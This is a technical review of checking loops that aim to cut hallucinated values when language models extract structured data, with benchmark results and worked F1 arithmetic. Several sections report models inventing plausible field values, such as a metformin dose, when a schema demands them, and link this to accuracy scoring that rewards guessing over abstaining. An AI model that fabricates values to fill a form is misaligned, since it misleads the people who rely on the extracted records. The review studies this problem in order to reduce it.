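# Self-refinement and self-validation loops for reducing hallucination in LLM information extraction

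## Fabricated values in extracted data, and the parts of a checking loop

Information extraction is the task of turning free text into structured data, such as the names and dates in a contract or the fields of a medical record. A schema lists the fields to extract, the type of each, and the values each may hold. Large language models (LLMs) have made the task far more flexible, because a user can give a model almost any document and schema and get back a completed record, usually in JSON, a text format of named fields and values.

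Some of the values an LLM extracts have no support in the source document. Researchers call this hallucination, the general term for confident output that is false or baseless. These errors are hard to spot in extracted data because an invented dose looks just like the real doses in the same column, so someone who later queries the database has no reason to doubt it. One common remedy is a loop in which the same model, or a second component, checks the extracted record and then deletes, corrects or sends back whatever looks doubtful. How well this can work depends a good deal on the type of error.

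### Four errors in one short note

Consider an invented clinical note:

> Woman, 58, seen for follow-up of type 2 diabetes. Continues metformin. Penicillin gives her a rash. Father died of colon cancer at 61. Next visit 3 March 2027.

A clinic wants four fields from it. In the table, "null" is the JSON value for an empty field.

| Field | Permitted content | Correct value | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
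| diagnoses | list of the patient's own conditions | type 2 diabetes | type 2 diabetes, colon cancer |
| metformin_dose_mg | number or null | null | 500 |
| allergies | list | penicillin | empty list |
| next_visit | date as YYYY-MM-DD | 2027-03-03 | 3 March 2027 |

The dose is a fabricated value, because the note gives no basis for it. Colon cancer is a misattributed value, because the note mentions it but is referring to the father. The missing penicillin allergy is an omission. The date is correct but in the wrong format, and it is the only one of the four errors that can be detected without the note. A program that checks the output against the schema can reject "3 March 2027", but it will accept the other three fields because values such as 500 and an empty list are valid under the schema.

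Standard classifications of hallucination don't fit the invented dose well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a review of 44 studies, uses a similar scheme with a further class for output that contradicts itself. But 500 mg contradicts nothing in the note, and since it is a common metformin dose, it may even be what the patient takes. It is still a fabrication, because the source must support an extracted value, even one that happens to be correct.

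Misattribution is easy to find in data extracted from real documents. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) shows several systems' output for a one-page payment statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurer. GPT-5.4 Nano returned the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as a patient's name. Datalab, a commercial extraction service, copied the status of a whole claim into a single service line's status field, which should have stayed blank.

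### Why models fill empty fields

Models fabricate values partly because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Pretraining teaches a model what birthdays look like, but for an obscure person nothing in the data favours one date over another.

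In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) estimate that, under idealised assumptions, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

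That result concerns recall from memory, whereas an extractor reads from a source. But the extractor is in much the same position when the source lacks the value it needs. Here the note contains no dose, but the training data presumably contain "metformin 500 mg" many times, so 500 is the natural continuation.

Later training reduces the tendency but doesn't remove it, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers score models. Suppose a guess has probability *p* of being right. Plain accuracy scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess scores *p* on average, which is better than leaving a blank whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer loses *L* points instead, a guess scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than a blank only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

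Of the ten influential benchmarks in their survey, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Such scoring can rank models that guess above models that decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini because GPT-5-mini often declined to answer. The incentive to guess is real, but we can't tell from this argument how much of the fabrication in any particular form comes from it.

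The form itself adds pressure, and Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, found a neat way to isolate it. The input is a social media post with 12,400 likes and a count of 870 replies, but no reply text. The question is what people are saying about the post, which nobody could know. Usman held the input and the question fixed and changed only the format of the answer. The model replied in prose, or filled a form in which every field allowed an escape value such as "insufficient_evidence", or filled a form with required fields and no escape. Any concrete description of the crowd counts as a fabrication. These are the rates for six of the thirteen models, in percent:

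| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 answered honestly in prose and when the form offered an escape value, but it fabricated values in all 40 trials once the fields became compulsory. Ten of the thirteen models fabricated values in every trial with the required form. That figure overstates the form's effect, because eight of the nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the required form in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation in prose, which is honest but breaks any program that needs JSON.

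Fabrication also depended on the type of field. In a second set of inputs, Usman gave models a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled the required sentiment field, which offered a fixed list of choices, in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quotation, because the free-text field let it write "no quote available". When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled every field correctly, so they were not withholding values indiscriminately.

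All nine open-weight models still fabricated values in 60% to 100% of trials when an escape value was available. An instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference under the required form for four of six models, although this test had only ten trials per model. Allowing null in every field is easy and sensible, but the PhantomFill results suggest that it mainly helps models that already tend to use it.

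A related problem occurs when the schema sets a minimum number of entries. *Padding to k* (2026) reports that open-weight models pad their lists to reach it. Its test documents contain some true items, so the padding can be real text from the document. The colon cancer error in the clinical note would be an example of this, unlike the 500 mg error.

Developers sometimes explicitly ask for filler. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests extraction from images. When an image has no value for a required field, the prompt instructs models to enter a row of hash marks in a text field without a default, or the first option in a field with a fixed list of choices. The hash marks are easy to recognise as filler afterwards, but the first option on a list of diagnoses could be mistaken for a diagnosis found in the image.

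### Counting errors

Precision is the share of returned items that are correct. Recall is the share of true items that the extractor returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a document contains 10 true facts and the extractor returns 12 items, of which 8 are correct, then:

- precision = 8/12 = 0.67
- recall = 8/10 = 0.80
- F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

Suppose a schema has 20 fields, 10 with an answer in the document and 10 that should stay empty. Extractor A answers all ten answerable fields, gets two of them wrong, and fills two of the fields that should be empty. Extractor B answers eight correctly, leaves two blank, and fills four of the fields that should be empty. Each returns 12 values, 8 of them correct, so both have an F1 score of 0.73, even though B filled twice as many fields that should have stayed empty.

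A separate fabrication rate brings this out:

fabrication rate = (fields that should be empty but hold a value) / (fields that should be empty)

A scores 20% and B scores 40%. The measure counts a misattributed value as a fabricated one if it appears in a field that should be empty. It also misses false entries in a list that should contain something, like the colon cancer in the patient's diagnoses, so evaluators have to count surplus list entries separately. The headline rate in Usman's study is a similar but coarser measure, since it counts whole outputs rather than single fields.

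F1 can also obscure the changes a checker makes. Suppose a checker deletes all four unsupported values from B's record and, by mistake, two correct ones. Six items remain, all correct, so precision is 1.0, recall is 0.6, and F1 is 0.75. F1 has barely changed, although the fabrication rate has dropped from 40% to zero and a quarter of the correct values have been lost. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the clinic is more concerned about false entries or gaps.

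Kalai and colleagues observed something similar in question answering. They had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain (decline to answer) if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The check would look harmful to a team that measured only accuracy, but it raised scores when a point was deducted for each wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, while its score with the deduction rose from 0.43 to 0.52. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while its score with the deduction rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

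### Two benchmarks named ExtractBench

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 share the name *ExtractBench*. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, mostly at Contextual AI, published one in February, and Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex published the other in July. Both test extraction from whole documents into JSON, but they treat empty fields differently.

| Source document | Model's output | Ferguson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
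|---|---|---|---|
| contains a value | field absent | omission | wrong, same as an explicit null |
| contains a value | different value | accuracy error | wrong |
| contains no value | a value | hallucination | wrong |
| contains a list | surplus entry | spurious item | lowers precision only |
| contains a list | entry absent | missed item | lowers recall only |

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish fields that are explicitly null from fields that are missing from the output. They rightly argue that omissions and hallucinations carry different risks and should be counted separately, but their published results give no hallucination rate.

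Zhang and colleagues treat null and absent as the same and give credit for a correct null. Under their rule, extractor A gets 16 of 20 fields right and extractor B gets 14, so the score separates the two. But it still cannot identify invented values, because an extractor that found only four of the ten true values and invented nothing would also get 14.

The February results from Ferguson and colleagues cover six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 documents. Only 107 of 210 attempts produced valid JSON, and just 4.6% of fields passed. The pass rate is this low largely because of one 369-field schema for company financial reports, which accounts for 84% of all field evaluations and for which no model produced valid output. Without that schema, the pass rate was 28.0%. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, though these were probably the easier cases.

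The providers' structured-output modes, which restrict the model to output that fits the schema, lowered validity from 51% to 37%, partly because providers rejected some schemas. Ferguson and colleagues suggest another reason, which is relevant to fabrication: a model in this mode must output every mandatory field, including difficult ones.

Results were different by July. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 documents. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus ranked first with an F1 of 95.6%, but LlamaIndex sells it, so readers may want to discount the ranking a little. GPT-5.5, running as a coding agent that could inspect files and write scripts, reached 93.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in a similar arrangement reached 87.1%. The GPT-5.5 agent also completed tax returns whose schemas had more than 1,300 fields.

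The two sets of numbers don't show an improvement from 5% to 95%, because the documents and scoring differ. Ferguson and colleagues can fail a whole list over discrepancies in its structure, while Zhang and colleagues score each cell and give credit for those correctly left blank, which are common in tax returns.

For checking loops, the kind of failure in the July data matters more than the ranking. Zhang and colleagues name over-extraction, or inventing a value for a blank field, as the characteristic error on dense forms. On long documents, the problem was omission. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those above fifty, where its precision was still 83.7% but its recall was 26.5%. A checker that only deletes values cannot correct these omissions.

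### The loop and its parts

Most checking schemes are variations on a few lines:

```
record = extract(document, schema)
repeat at most N times:
    doubtful = check(record, document, schema)
    if doubtful is empty: stop
    record = delete_or_revise(record, doubtful, document)
return record
```

The extractor is the model call that produces the first record. The checker, which some papers call a verifier or critic, is a model call or an ordinary program that judges the items in that record. In self-validation, the same model judges its own extraction without necessarily changing it. In self-refinement, it also rewrites the extraction after criticising it, as in the Self-Refine method. Deleting a correct value creates an omission, while revising one can turn it into a wrong value, called a corruption, that looks as trustworthy as the rest of the record.

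*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a project that extracts solar cell data from scientific papers. If the LLM's output does not fit the project's data model, the software sends the request again with the error message attached, up to three times. This is a complete loop, but on the clinical note it would catch only the date. The project adds a separate validation step because LLMs occasionally invent plausible-looking numbers.

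This kind of format loop could do harm. Suppose the schema required a metformin dose and the model correctly left it out. The format check would fail, and the retry prompt would flag a missing required number. Given how GPT-5.5 behaved on Usman's required forms, the model would probably then fill in 500. No one appears to have measured this effect directly, but the risk is a good reason to allow null before adding retries.

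A checker needs the note to catch the other three errors. Extraction seems well suited to checking because this evidence is in the input. A checker can look for an extracted dose in the note, and here a text search finds no "500". By contrast, nothing in the prompt can confirm or refute a birthday that a model states from memory. Even with the evidence available, a model may still be no better at judging an extraction than at producing one.

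They are not equally useful for every error. A text search for "colon cancer" succeeds, so the checker has to work out whose cancer it was. The penicillin allergy is missing from the record, so a checker that goes through only the returned items will miss it. Confirming that a dose is absent requires reading the whole document, which is easy with five sentences and much harder with a hundred pages.

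Even locating the evidence for a correct value is still difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested grounding, which means linking each value to its place in the source, and gave credit only when both the value and the location were right. The best system scored an F1 of 84.9% when it had to locate the right page and 46.4% when it had to locate the right words.

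## Asking the model to accept or reject each extracted item

In the simplest checking loop, a program asks the model one yes-or-no question about each extracted item and deletes the item if the answer is no. For the clinical note, it would ask whether colon cancer is one of the patient's own conditions, then whether the patient takes 500 mg of metformin. Some variants require the model to quote evidence before answering, or let it revise a value instead of rejecting it.

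Most tests of this loop use named entity recognition or relation extraction. The first means finding names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or location. The second means finding how two entities are connected, for instance that a drug treats a disease. Both tasks have public datasets in which human annotators marked the right answers, so researchers can count how many correct and incorrect items a checker deletes.

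### The yes/no check in GPT-NER

*GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the check because GPT-3 often marked entities in sentences that contained none. For example, when prompted for locations in a headline about a rare Hendrix song that sold for $17, GPT-3 marked "Hendrix". The check gives the same model a new prompt containing the headline and a yes-or-no question about whether "Hendrix" is a location. If the answer is no, the program drops "Hendrix".

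The check works without examples, but it did slightly better when the prompt included solved ones. Wang and colleagues chose these by their similarity to the word being checked, not to the whole sentence, because "he is a soldier" and "John is a soldier" mean nearly the same thing but only the second contains a name. An ordinary entity tagger, trained on the dataset, converts each word into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning in context). The program then finds the training words whose vectors are closest to that of the word being checked, such as "Hendrix". Each becomes an example with the answer "yes" if the annotators gave that word the entity type in question, and "no" otherwise.

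The sample prompt counts "Britain" as a location but not the "British" in "British mutton", so the examples also teach the model the dataset's conventions. But they require a labelled training set and a trained tagger, which many people who use an LLM for extraction don't have.

The measured gain was small. On CoNLL2003, a standard set of English news stories, the check raised F1 from 90.0% to 90.6% when its prompt had no examples and to 90.9% when it did. On three other datasets (OntoNotes 5.0, ACE2004 and ACE2005) it added about half a point. The choice of examples in the original extraction prompt had a much larger effect on CoNLL2003, where F1 was 72.6% with random examples and 90.0% with examples chosen by word similarity. Adding the check to the prompt with random examples raised F1 only to 73.4%.

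Recall on CoNLL2003 rose from 91.4% to 92.1% with the check, although deleting items can't recover an entity that the extractor missed. Something else must have changed between the two measurements, perhaps the extraction itself, so the check may not have produced the whole gain.

Many of the same researchers then tried this check on ChatGPT in *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023). In their example, "Hunan Office in Beijing", the model should reject "Hunan" as a location because it is part of the office's name. The check added 0.5 to 1.5 points on three question-answering datasets and 0.5 to 0.8 points on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

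### What deletion does to precision, recall and F1

Whether a check of this kind helps depends on the extractor as well as the checker. Suppose the extractor has precision *P* and recall *R*, and the checker keeps a share *t* of the correct items and removes a share *r* of the wrong ones. For every item the extractor returned, *tP* correct items and (1 − *r*)(1 − *P*) wrong ones remain. So:

- new precision = *tP* / (*tP* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *P*))
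- new recall = *tR*

Precision rises when *t* is greater than 1 − *r*, that is, when the checker keeps a larger share of the correct items than of the wrong ones. Recall can only fall or stay the same.

F1 is easier to follow with counts. Let *C* be the number of correct items returned, *M* the number of all items returned, and *N* the number of true items in the source. Then *P* = *C*/*M* and *R* = *C*/*N*, which gives F1 = 2*C*/(*M* + *N*). If the checker deletes *d* items, of which *c* were correct, the result is:

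new F1 = 2(*C* − *c*) / (*M* + *N* − *d*)

This exceeds the old F1 when *c*/*d* < *C*/(*M* + *N*). The right-hand side is half the old F1, so deletion raises F1 only when the fraction of deleted items that were correct is below half the old F1.

Extractor B from the earlier example had an F1 of 0.73, so its limit was 0.36. Two of the six items deleted from its record were correct, and F1 barely rose because that share, 0.33, is just under the limit.

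A checker that raises F1 for a weak extractor can lower it for a strong one. Suppose a checker keeps 96% of correct items and removes 60% of wrong ones. If it receives 1,000 items from an extractor with 40% precision and 90% recall, it deletes 360 wrong items and 16 correct ones, and F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.72. If the extractor instead has 95% precision and the same recall, the checker deletes 30 wrong items and 38 correct ones. Precision still rises from 95% to 98%, but F1 falls from 0.924 to 0.918.

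The extractor's accuracy matters when applying results from 2023 to the extractors of late 2026. If 95% of the extracted items are correct, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of correct items deletes about as many correct items as there are errors in the record.

F1 is only one way to weigh the two kinds of loss. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, which deducts *L* points for a wrong answer, deletion helps when the correct share among the deleted items is below *L*/(1 + *L*), the same threshold as for guessing. This limit is often much looser than F1's, so the same checker can raise one score and lower the other.

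### Follow-up questions in ChatExtract

The most impressive result for accept-or-reject checking comes from materials science. Polak and Morgan (2024), in *Extracting accurate materials data from research papers with conversational language models*, built a workflow called ChatExtract that collects triplets of material, value and unit from research papers. It runs as follows:

1. The model reads each sentence and decides whether it contains a value for the wanted property.
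2. If so, the program adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence, which usually supply the name of the material.
3. The model decides whether the passage holds one value or several.
4. For a single value, it answers separate questions about the value, unit and material, and it may answer that the information is missing.
5. For several values, it fills in a table. The program then asks a yes/no question about each entry, worded to suggest that the table may contain mistakes.

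A negative answer at the last step discards the whole sentence, including any other values in it, so the deletion is coarser than GPT-NER's. All the questions are asked in one conversation, and each repeats the passage.

The main test used bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. Papers often report it beside other quantities with similar names and the same units. Polak and Morgan ran the workflow with and without the follow-up questions on 100 sentences containing 179 data points, and on another 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but no bulk modulus. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages they reported.

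| Model | Follow-ups | Precision | Recall | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 42.7% | 98.9% | 177 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 90.8% | 87.7% | 157 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 26.5% | 78.2% | 140 | 388 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 70.1% | 65.4% | 117 | 50 |

With GPT-4, the questions removed about 222 wrong triplets and 20 correct ones. Correct triplets made up 8% of the deletions, far below the limit of 30%. F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.89.

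Nearly all of that gain came from sentences with nothing to extract. In passages that did contain data, GPT-4's precision was already 99% or higher without follow-up questions. For passages with several values, the questions raised precision from 99.2% to 100% but cut recall from 98.4% to 82.7%. The questions were worthwhile overall because irrelevant sentences outnumbered relevant ones by 19 to 1. If someone already knows that a passage contains the value they want, the questions would probably do more harm than good.

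Polak and Morgan believe the wording that invites doubt is the most important feature. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they removed the follow-up questions instead of replacing them with neutrally worded ones. They also tested the value of a continuous conversation by asking GPT-3.5 each question in a fresh chat. Precision stayed at 70%, but recall fell from 65.4% to 54.7%. They attribute the drop to the model rejecting too many correct triplets without the context that connects the questions.

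### The BioRED critic study

A more recent study is less encouraging, although its abstract suggests otherwise. Assi, Karabadji and colleagues presented *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* at a workshop in April 2026. They used 75 abstracts from BioRED, a dataset of 600 biomedical abstracts with annotated entities and relations. The extractor received the list of entities and had to find the relations between them, such as an association or a positive correlation.

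The model then used a second prompt, the critic, to check whether the text explicitly supported each relation, looking for negation, speculation and the wrong direction. It labelled each relation correct, negated, speculative or incorrect, and the program kept only those labelled correct. For example, when a sentence said that metformin was not recommended for some patients, the extractor returned that metformin treats them, and the critic rejected this as negated.

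With no examples in the prompt, the critic cut false positives for Llama-3.2, a small open-weight model, by 58.5%, from 1,089 to 452. But precision rose only from 0.050 to 0.079, because the extractor had found so few correct relations to begin with, and recall fell from 0.090 to 0.062. The published figures imply that the critic deleted about 18 correct relations along with 637 wrong ones. Correct relations therefore made up about 2.8% of the deletions, just under the 3.2% above which F1 would have fallen, so F1 rose only from 0.064 to 0.070.

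The other main result is 74.1% precision for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which the abstract describes as competitive with supervised methods (models trained on the dataset's own labels). The table below shows the critic's effect on each model's results. All the correct counts, and the F1 scores after the critic for every model except Llama-3.2, were calculated from the published precision, recall and false-positive figures.

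| Model | Correct relations | Wrong relations | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, no example | 57 → 39 | 1,089 → 452 | 0.050 → 0.079 | 0.064 → 0.070 |
| Llama-3.2, one example | 59 → 52 | 395 → 234 | 0.130 → 0.182 | 0.109 → 0.114 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47 → 20 | 95 → 7 | 0.331 → 0.741 | 0.122 → 0.06 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, extended thinking | 39 → 22 | 31 → 11 | 0.557 → 0.667 | 0.111 → 0.07 |
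| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 52 → 35 | 68 → 37 | 0.433 → 0.486 | 0.138 → 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 163 → 155 | 263 → 234 | 0.383 → 0.399 | 0.307 → 0.30 |

By this calculation, the critic deleted 27 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 47 correct relations. The 74.1% precision means that 20 of the 27 surviving relations were correct, from abstracts that contain about 635. Because so few relations survived, the 95% confidence interval for that precision is wide, from roughly 55% to 87%. The result is "competitive" only in precision, since F1 fell by half, to about 0.06, while Assi and colleagues put supervised models at 0.6 to 0.7.

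The paper's tables are inconsistent about which figures include the critic. According to its caption, the table comparing the models shows results with the critic on, but its precision figures for Claude and Gemini match the figures for extraction before the critic in another table. Llama-3.2's precision of 0.182 is reported in one place as the result after the critic and in another as the result before it, with 0.307 after. The table above is based on the assumption that the Claude and Gemini recall figures describe extraction alone. That seems right, because they then imply the same total of about 635 true relations as the Llama-3.2 figures do. The estimate that over half of Claude's correct relations disappeared doesn't depend on recall.

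The critic can still be useful. It removed 88 wrong relations from Claude's output, along with 27 correct ones. If each correct relation counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the score rises from −48 to +13. That might suit a curator who wants a short list of fairly reliable leads, but probably not someone building a database of known relations, because the filtered list contains about 3% of them.

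Assi and colleagues also compared the critic with extended thinking, in which the model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers. Extended thinking alone raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's precision from 33.1% to 55.7%. The model returned 64 fewer wrong relations and 8 fewer correct ones than in standard mode, so it avoided eight errors for each correct relation lost, compared with about three for the critic. When the critic followed extended thinking, it removed 20 wrong relations and 17 correct ones.

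These numbers are small and may come from single runs, but they suggest that extra computation is better spent on the extraction than on a separate check. Assi and colleagues conclude that the critic helps mid-tier models most and frontier models less. That fits Gemini 3 Pro, where the critic removed only 11% of errors, but not Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where it removed 93%.

### When the model and the annotators use different definitions

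A single solved example reduced Llama-3.2's false positives from 1,089 to 395, compared with 452 for the critic, without reducing the number of correct relations. The example showed the model how to copy entity names exactly and how to translate ordinary phrases into BioRED's labels, so that "causing" becomes a positive correlation. Assi and colleagues infer that much of the error without examples was a mismatch of definitions, not hallucination. This seems right, and it limits what any critic can do. If the extractor writes "results in" where the dataset's label is "positive correlation", the text still supports the relation, so a critic checking for support is right to approve it.

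Mraz, Curk and Zupan (2026), in *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, found the same problem without using a critic in BioREDirect, a related dataset. Qwen3.5-27B had their best overall F1, 0.44, compared with 0.56 for a supervised model. Much of the gap came from the label "association", which annotators use when they can't settle on anything more specific. Gemma 4 31B scored between 0.20 and 0.29 on that label, while the supervised model scored 0.54.

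One abstract says that the molecule SNHG15 was found to bind to another, miR-18a, but the official label is "association", so an extractor that answers "bind" is marked wrong. A careful critic would read the sentence and keep "bind", even though rejecting this true statement would improve the score.

One remedy is to give the checker the dataset's conventions. In *ANCHOR-RE*, Ming, Han and colleagues (2026) ran an extractor on labelled training sentences and collected the relations it reported that the annotators had not marked. A model then turned these errors into a list of questions for each type of relation, and the researchers kept the version that scored best on separate validation data. During extraction, the checker applies the questions for the relevant type to each reported relation and rejects the relation if any of them reveals a known kind of error.

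With a proprietary model, the full system raised F1 from 0.769 to 0.881 on a drug interaction dataset, from 0.654 to 0.676 on SemRepGS, and from 0.937 to 0.941 on ChemProt. The system also adds retrieved examples and facts from biomedical databases, so it's unclear how much of these gains came from the checker. The questions, like GPT-NER's examples, depend on labelled data. In a separate test on biomedical articles from 2026, human reviewers judged 69% of 500 sampled relations correct.

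Technical definitions make judging harder for people too. In *ToMMeR* (2025), an LLM and human annotators agreed on whether a span of text was a valid entity for 91.5% of spans from MultiNERD, which covers everyday entities, but for only 78.5% from GENIA, which covers molecular biology. Kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.45 for MultiNERD and 0.24 for GENIA. The paper attributes the lower agreement on GENIA to ambiguity about where biomedical terms begin and end, which non-expert annotators also found difficult. This ambiguity means that a checker wrongly deletes more items in specialised fields.

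### Different effects on different types of entity

A check can work well for names and badly for dates, and an overall score can hide the difference. *Generative AI for Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Language Nepali* (Neupane, Chapagain and colleagues, 2025) applied the GPT-NER check to Nepali news with GPT-4o. It used 100 random test examples because checking the full test set would have been too expensive. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

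| Entity type | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct kept | Wrong removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.78 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.85 → 0.93 | 100% | 73% |
| Location | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.70 | 100% | 48% |
| Organisation | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.82 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 88% | 62% |
| Event | 0.07 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 100% | about a third |
| Date | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.59 → 0.33 | 32% | 76% |
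| All | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.69 | 84% | 57% |

For people, the check removed nearly three quarters of the errors with no measurable loss of correct items. For dates, it kept 32% of the correct items and 24% of the wrong ones, which is barely better than deleting three quarters of the dates at random. Overall F1 still rose by six points.

Neupane and colleagues conclude that the check needs adjusting for each entity type, but they don't explain what went wrong with dates. The cause may be another mismatch of definitions. The extraction prompt contained ten solved examples, whereas their sample check contains only the question of whether a word is an entity of the given type, with no definition or example. Whatever the cause, the simplest fix is to test the check on a labelled sample and switch it off for the types where it makes results worse.

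Results on car adverts vary similarly. In *AutoSpecNER*, Lee, Ventirozos and colleagues (2026) extracted 15 types of vehicle specification and asked the model to confirm each extracted entity. The model should answer "yes" only if the entity is in the text and has the right type and exactly the right boundaries. In preliminary tests, F1 weighted by the frequency of each type rose from 0.375 to 0.409 for Mistral-7B and from 0.473 to 0.481 for LLaMA3-8B. The gain for LLaMA3-8B was much larger on battery capacity, where F1 rose from 0.291 to 0.552.

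In the boundary condition, a better score can mean a less useful record. LLMs in this study often returned "408" where the annotators had marked "408 horsepower". Because "408" counts as wrong, deleting it improves precision, but a buyer comparing cars would presumably prefer "408" to a blank. Lee and colleagues estimate that the check also doubled the number of model queries, to about 3,270 for 109 test adverts.

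The most recent of these experiments found almost no effect. Wang (2026), in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets*, tested Gemma 4 26B-A4B in November 2026 on 214 tweets that were difficult for a smaller, specially trained model. The extraction prompt contained definitions of the entity types and 40 similar examples, and the check repeated the relevant definition. Precision rose, recall fell from 71.71% to 70.17%, and F1 changed by 0.03 points. Wang does not break down the check's results by entity type.

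The published scores imply that Gemma 4 returned about 436 entities and rejected about 18 of them, six of which were correct. Removing entities leaves F1 unchanged when the share of correct ones among them is half the F1. Here that share was about a third, almost exactly half the F1 of 67.7%, so the score did not change. GPT-4o had deleted too many dates, whereas Gemma 4 approved about 96% of its own answers, even though more than a third of them were wrong.

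## Checking each value against the source text and searching for omissions

A model can answer "yes" to a check without pointing to anything in the source, and deleting items cannot recover a fact that the extractor missed. Some systems therefore require a quotation for each extracted value, so that a program or a person can look it up, and search separately for missing facts.

### The four steps of self-verification

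Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, combined the two in a pipeline for medical text. Each step is a separate call to the same model:

1. Extraction: the model lists the items that the prompt requests.
2. Omission search: the model looks for items missing from the list.
3. Evidence: the model quotes a short passage of the source for each item.
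4. Pruning: the model uses the quotations to remove wrong items.

In their example, a clinical note supports two diagnoses, hypertension and a right adrenal mass. The first step finds only hypertension. The omission search adds the adrenal mass, but also liver fibrosis. The passage the model then quotes as evidence shows that the doctors had ruled out liver fibrosis, so the last step removes it. A text search for "liver fibrosis" would have missed this error because the words are in the note.

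Gero and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on several tasks. From 100 abstracts of clinical trials, the models had to name the trial arms, meaning the treatments that the trial compared. From 105 snippets of clinical notes, they had to name the medications. From 250 hospital records per task, they had to produce ICD codes, the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. The codes don't appear in the records, so the model extracted diagnoses first and converted them at the end. These are the F1 scores for plain extraction and for the full pipeline:

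| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial arms | 0.342 → 0.456 | 0.419 → 0.530 | 0.512 → 0.575 |
| Medication names | 0.892 → 0.898 | 0.884 → 0.910 | 0.929 → 0.935 |
| ICD-9 codes, MIMIC-III records | 0.593 → 0.619 | 0.652 → 0.678 | 0.431 → 0.435 |
| ICD-9 codes, MIMIC-IV records | 0.693 → 0.713 | 0.718 → 0.755 | 0.691 → 0.702 |
| ICD-10 codes, MIMIC-IV records | 0.448 → 0.464 | 0.487 → 0.533 | 0.434 → 0.442 |

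F1 rose in all 15 comparisons, but most gains were small. The three gains for trial arms averaged nearly 0.10, and the other twelve averaged about 0.02. In five of the nine coding comparisons, the gain was smaller than the standard error of the original score.

The 15 gains average 0.035, but the paper reports an average of 0.056. The appendix doesn't explain the difference. The most likely cause is a missing task. The text reports a gain of more than 0.3 for GPT-4 on medication status (whether a drug is active, discontinued or neither), but the table covers only medication names. Three more pairs with gains totalling about 0.49 would raise the average to 0.056, and GPT-4's gain on medication status would account for more than 0.3 of that total.

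Running the steps in separate calls seems to matter. When Gero and colleagues combined all the steps in a single prompt, F1 was lower than for plain extraction in five of six comparisons and nearly equal in the sixth. ChatGPT's score on medication names fell from 0.892 to 0.758.

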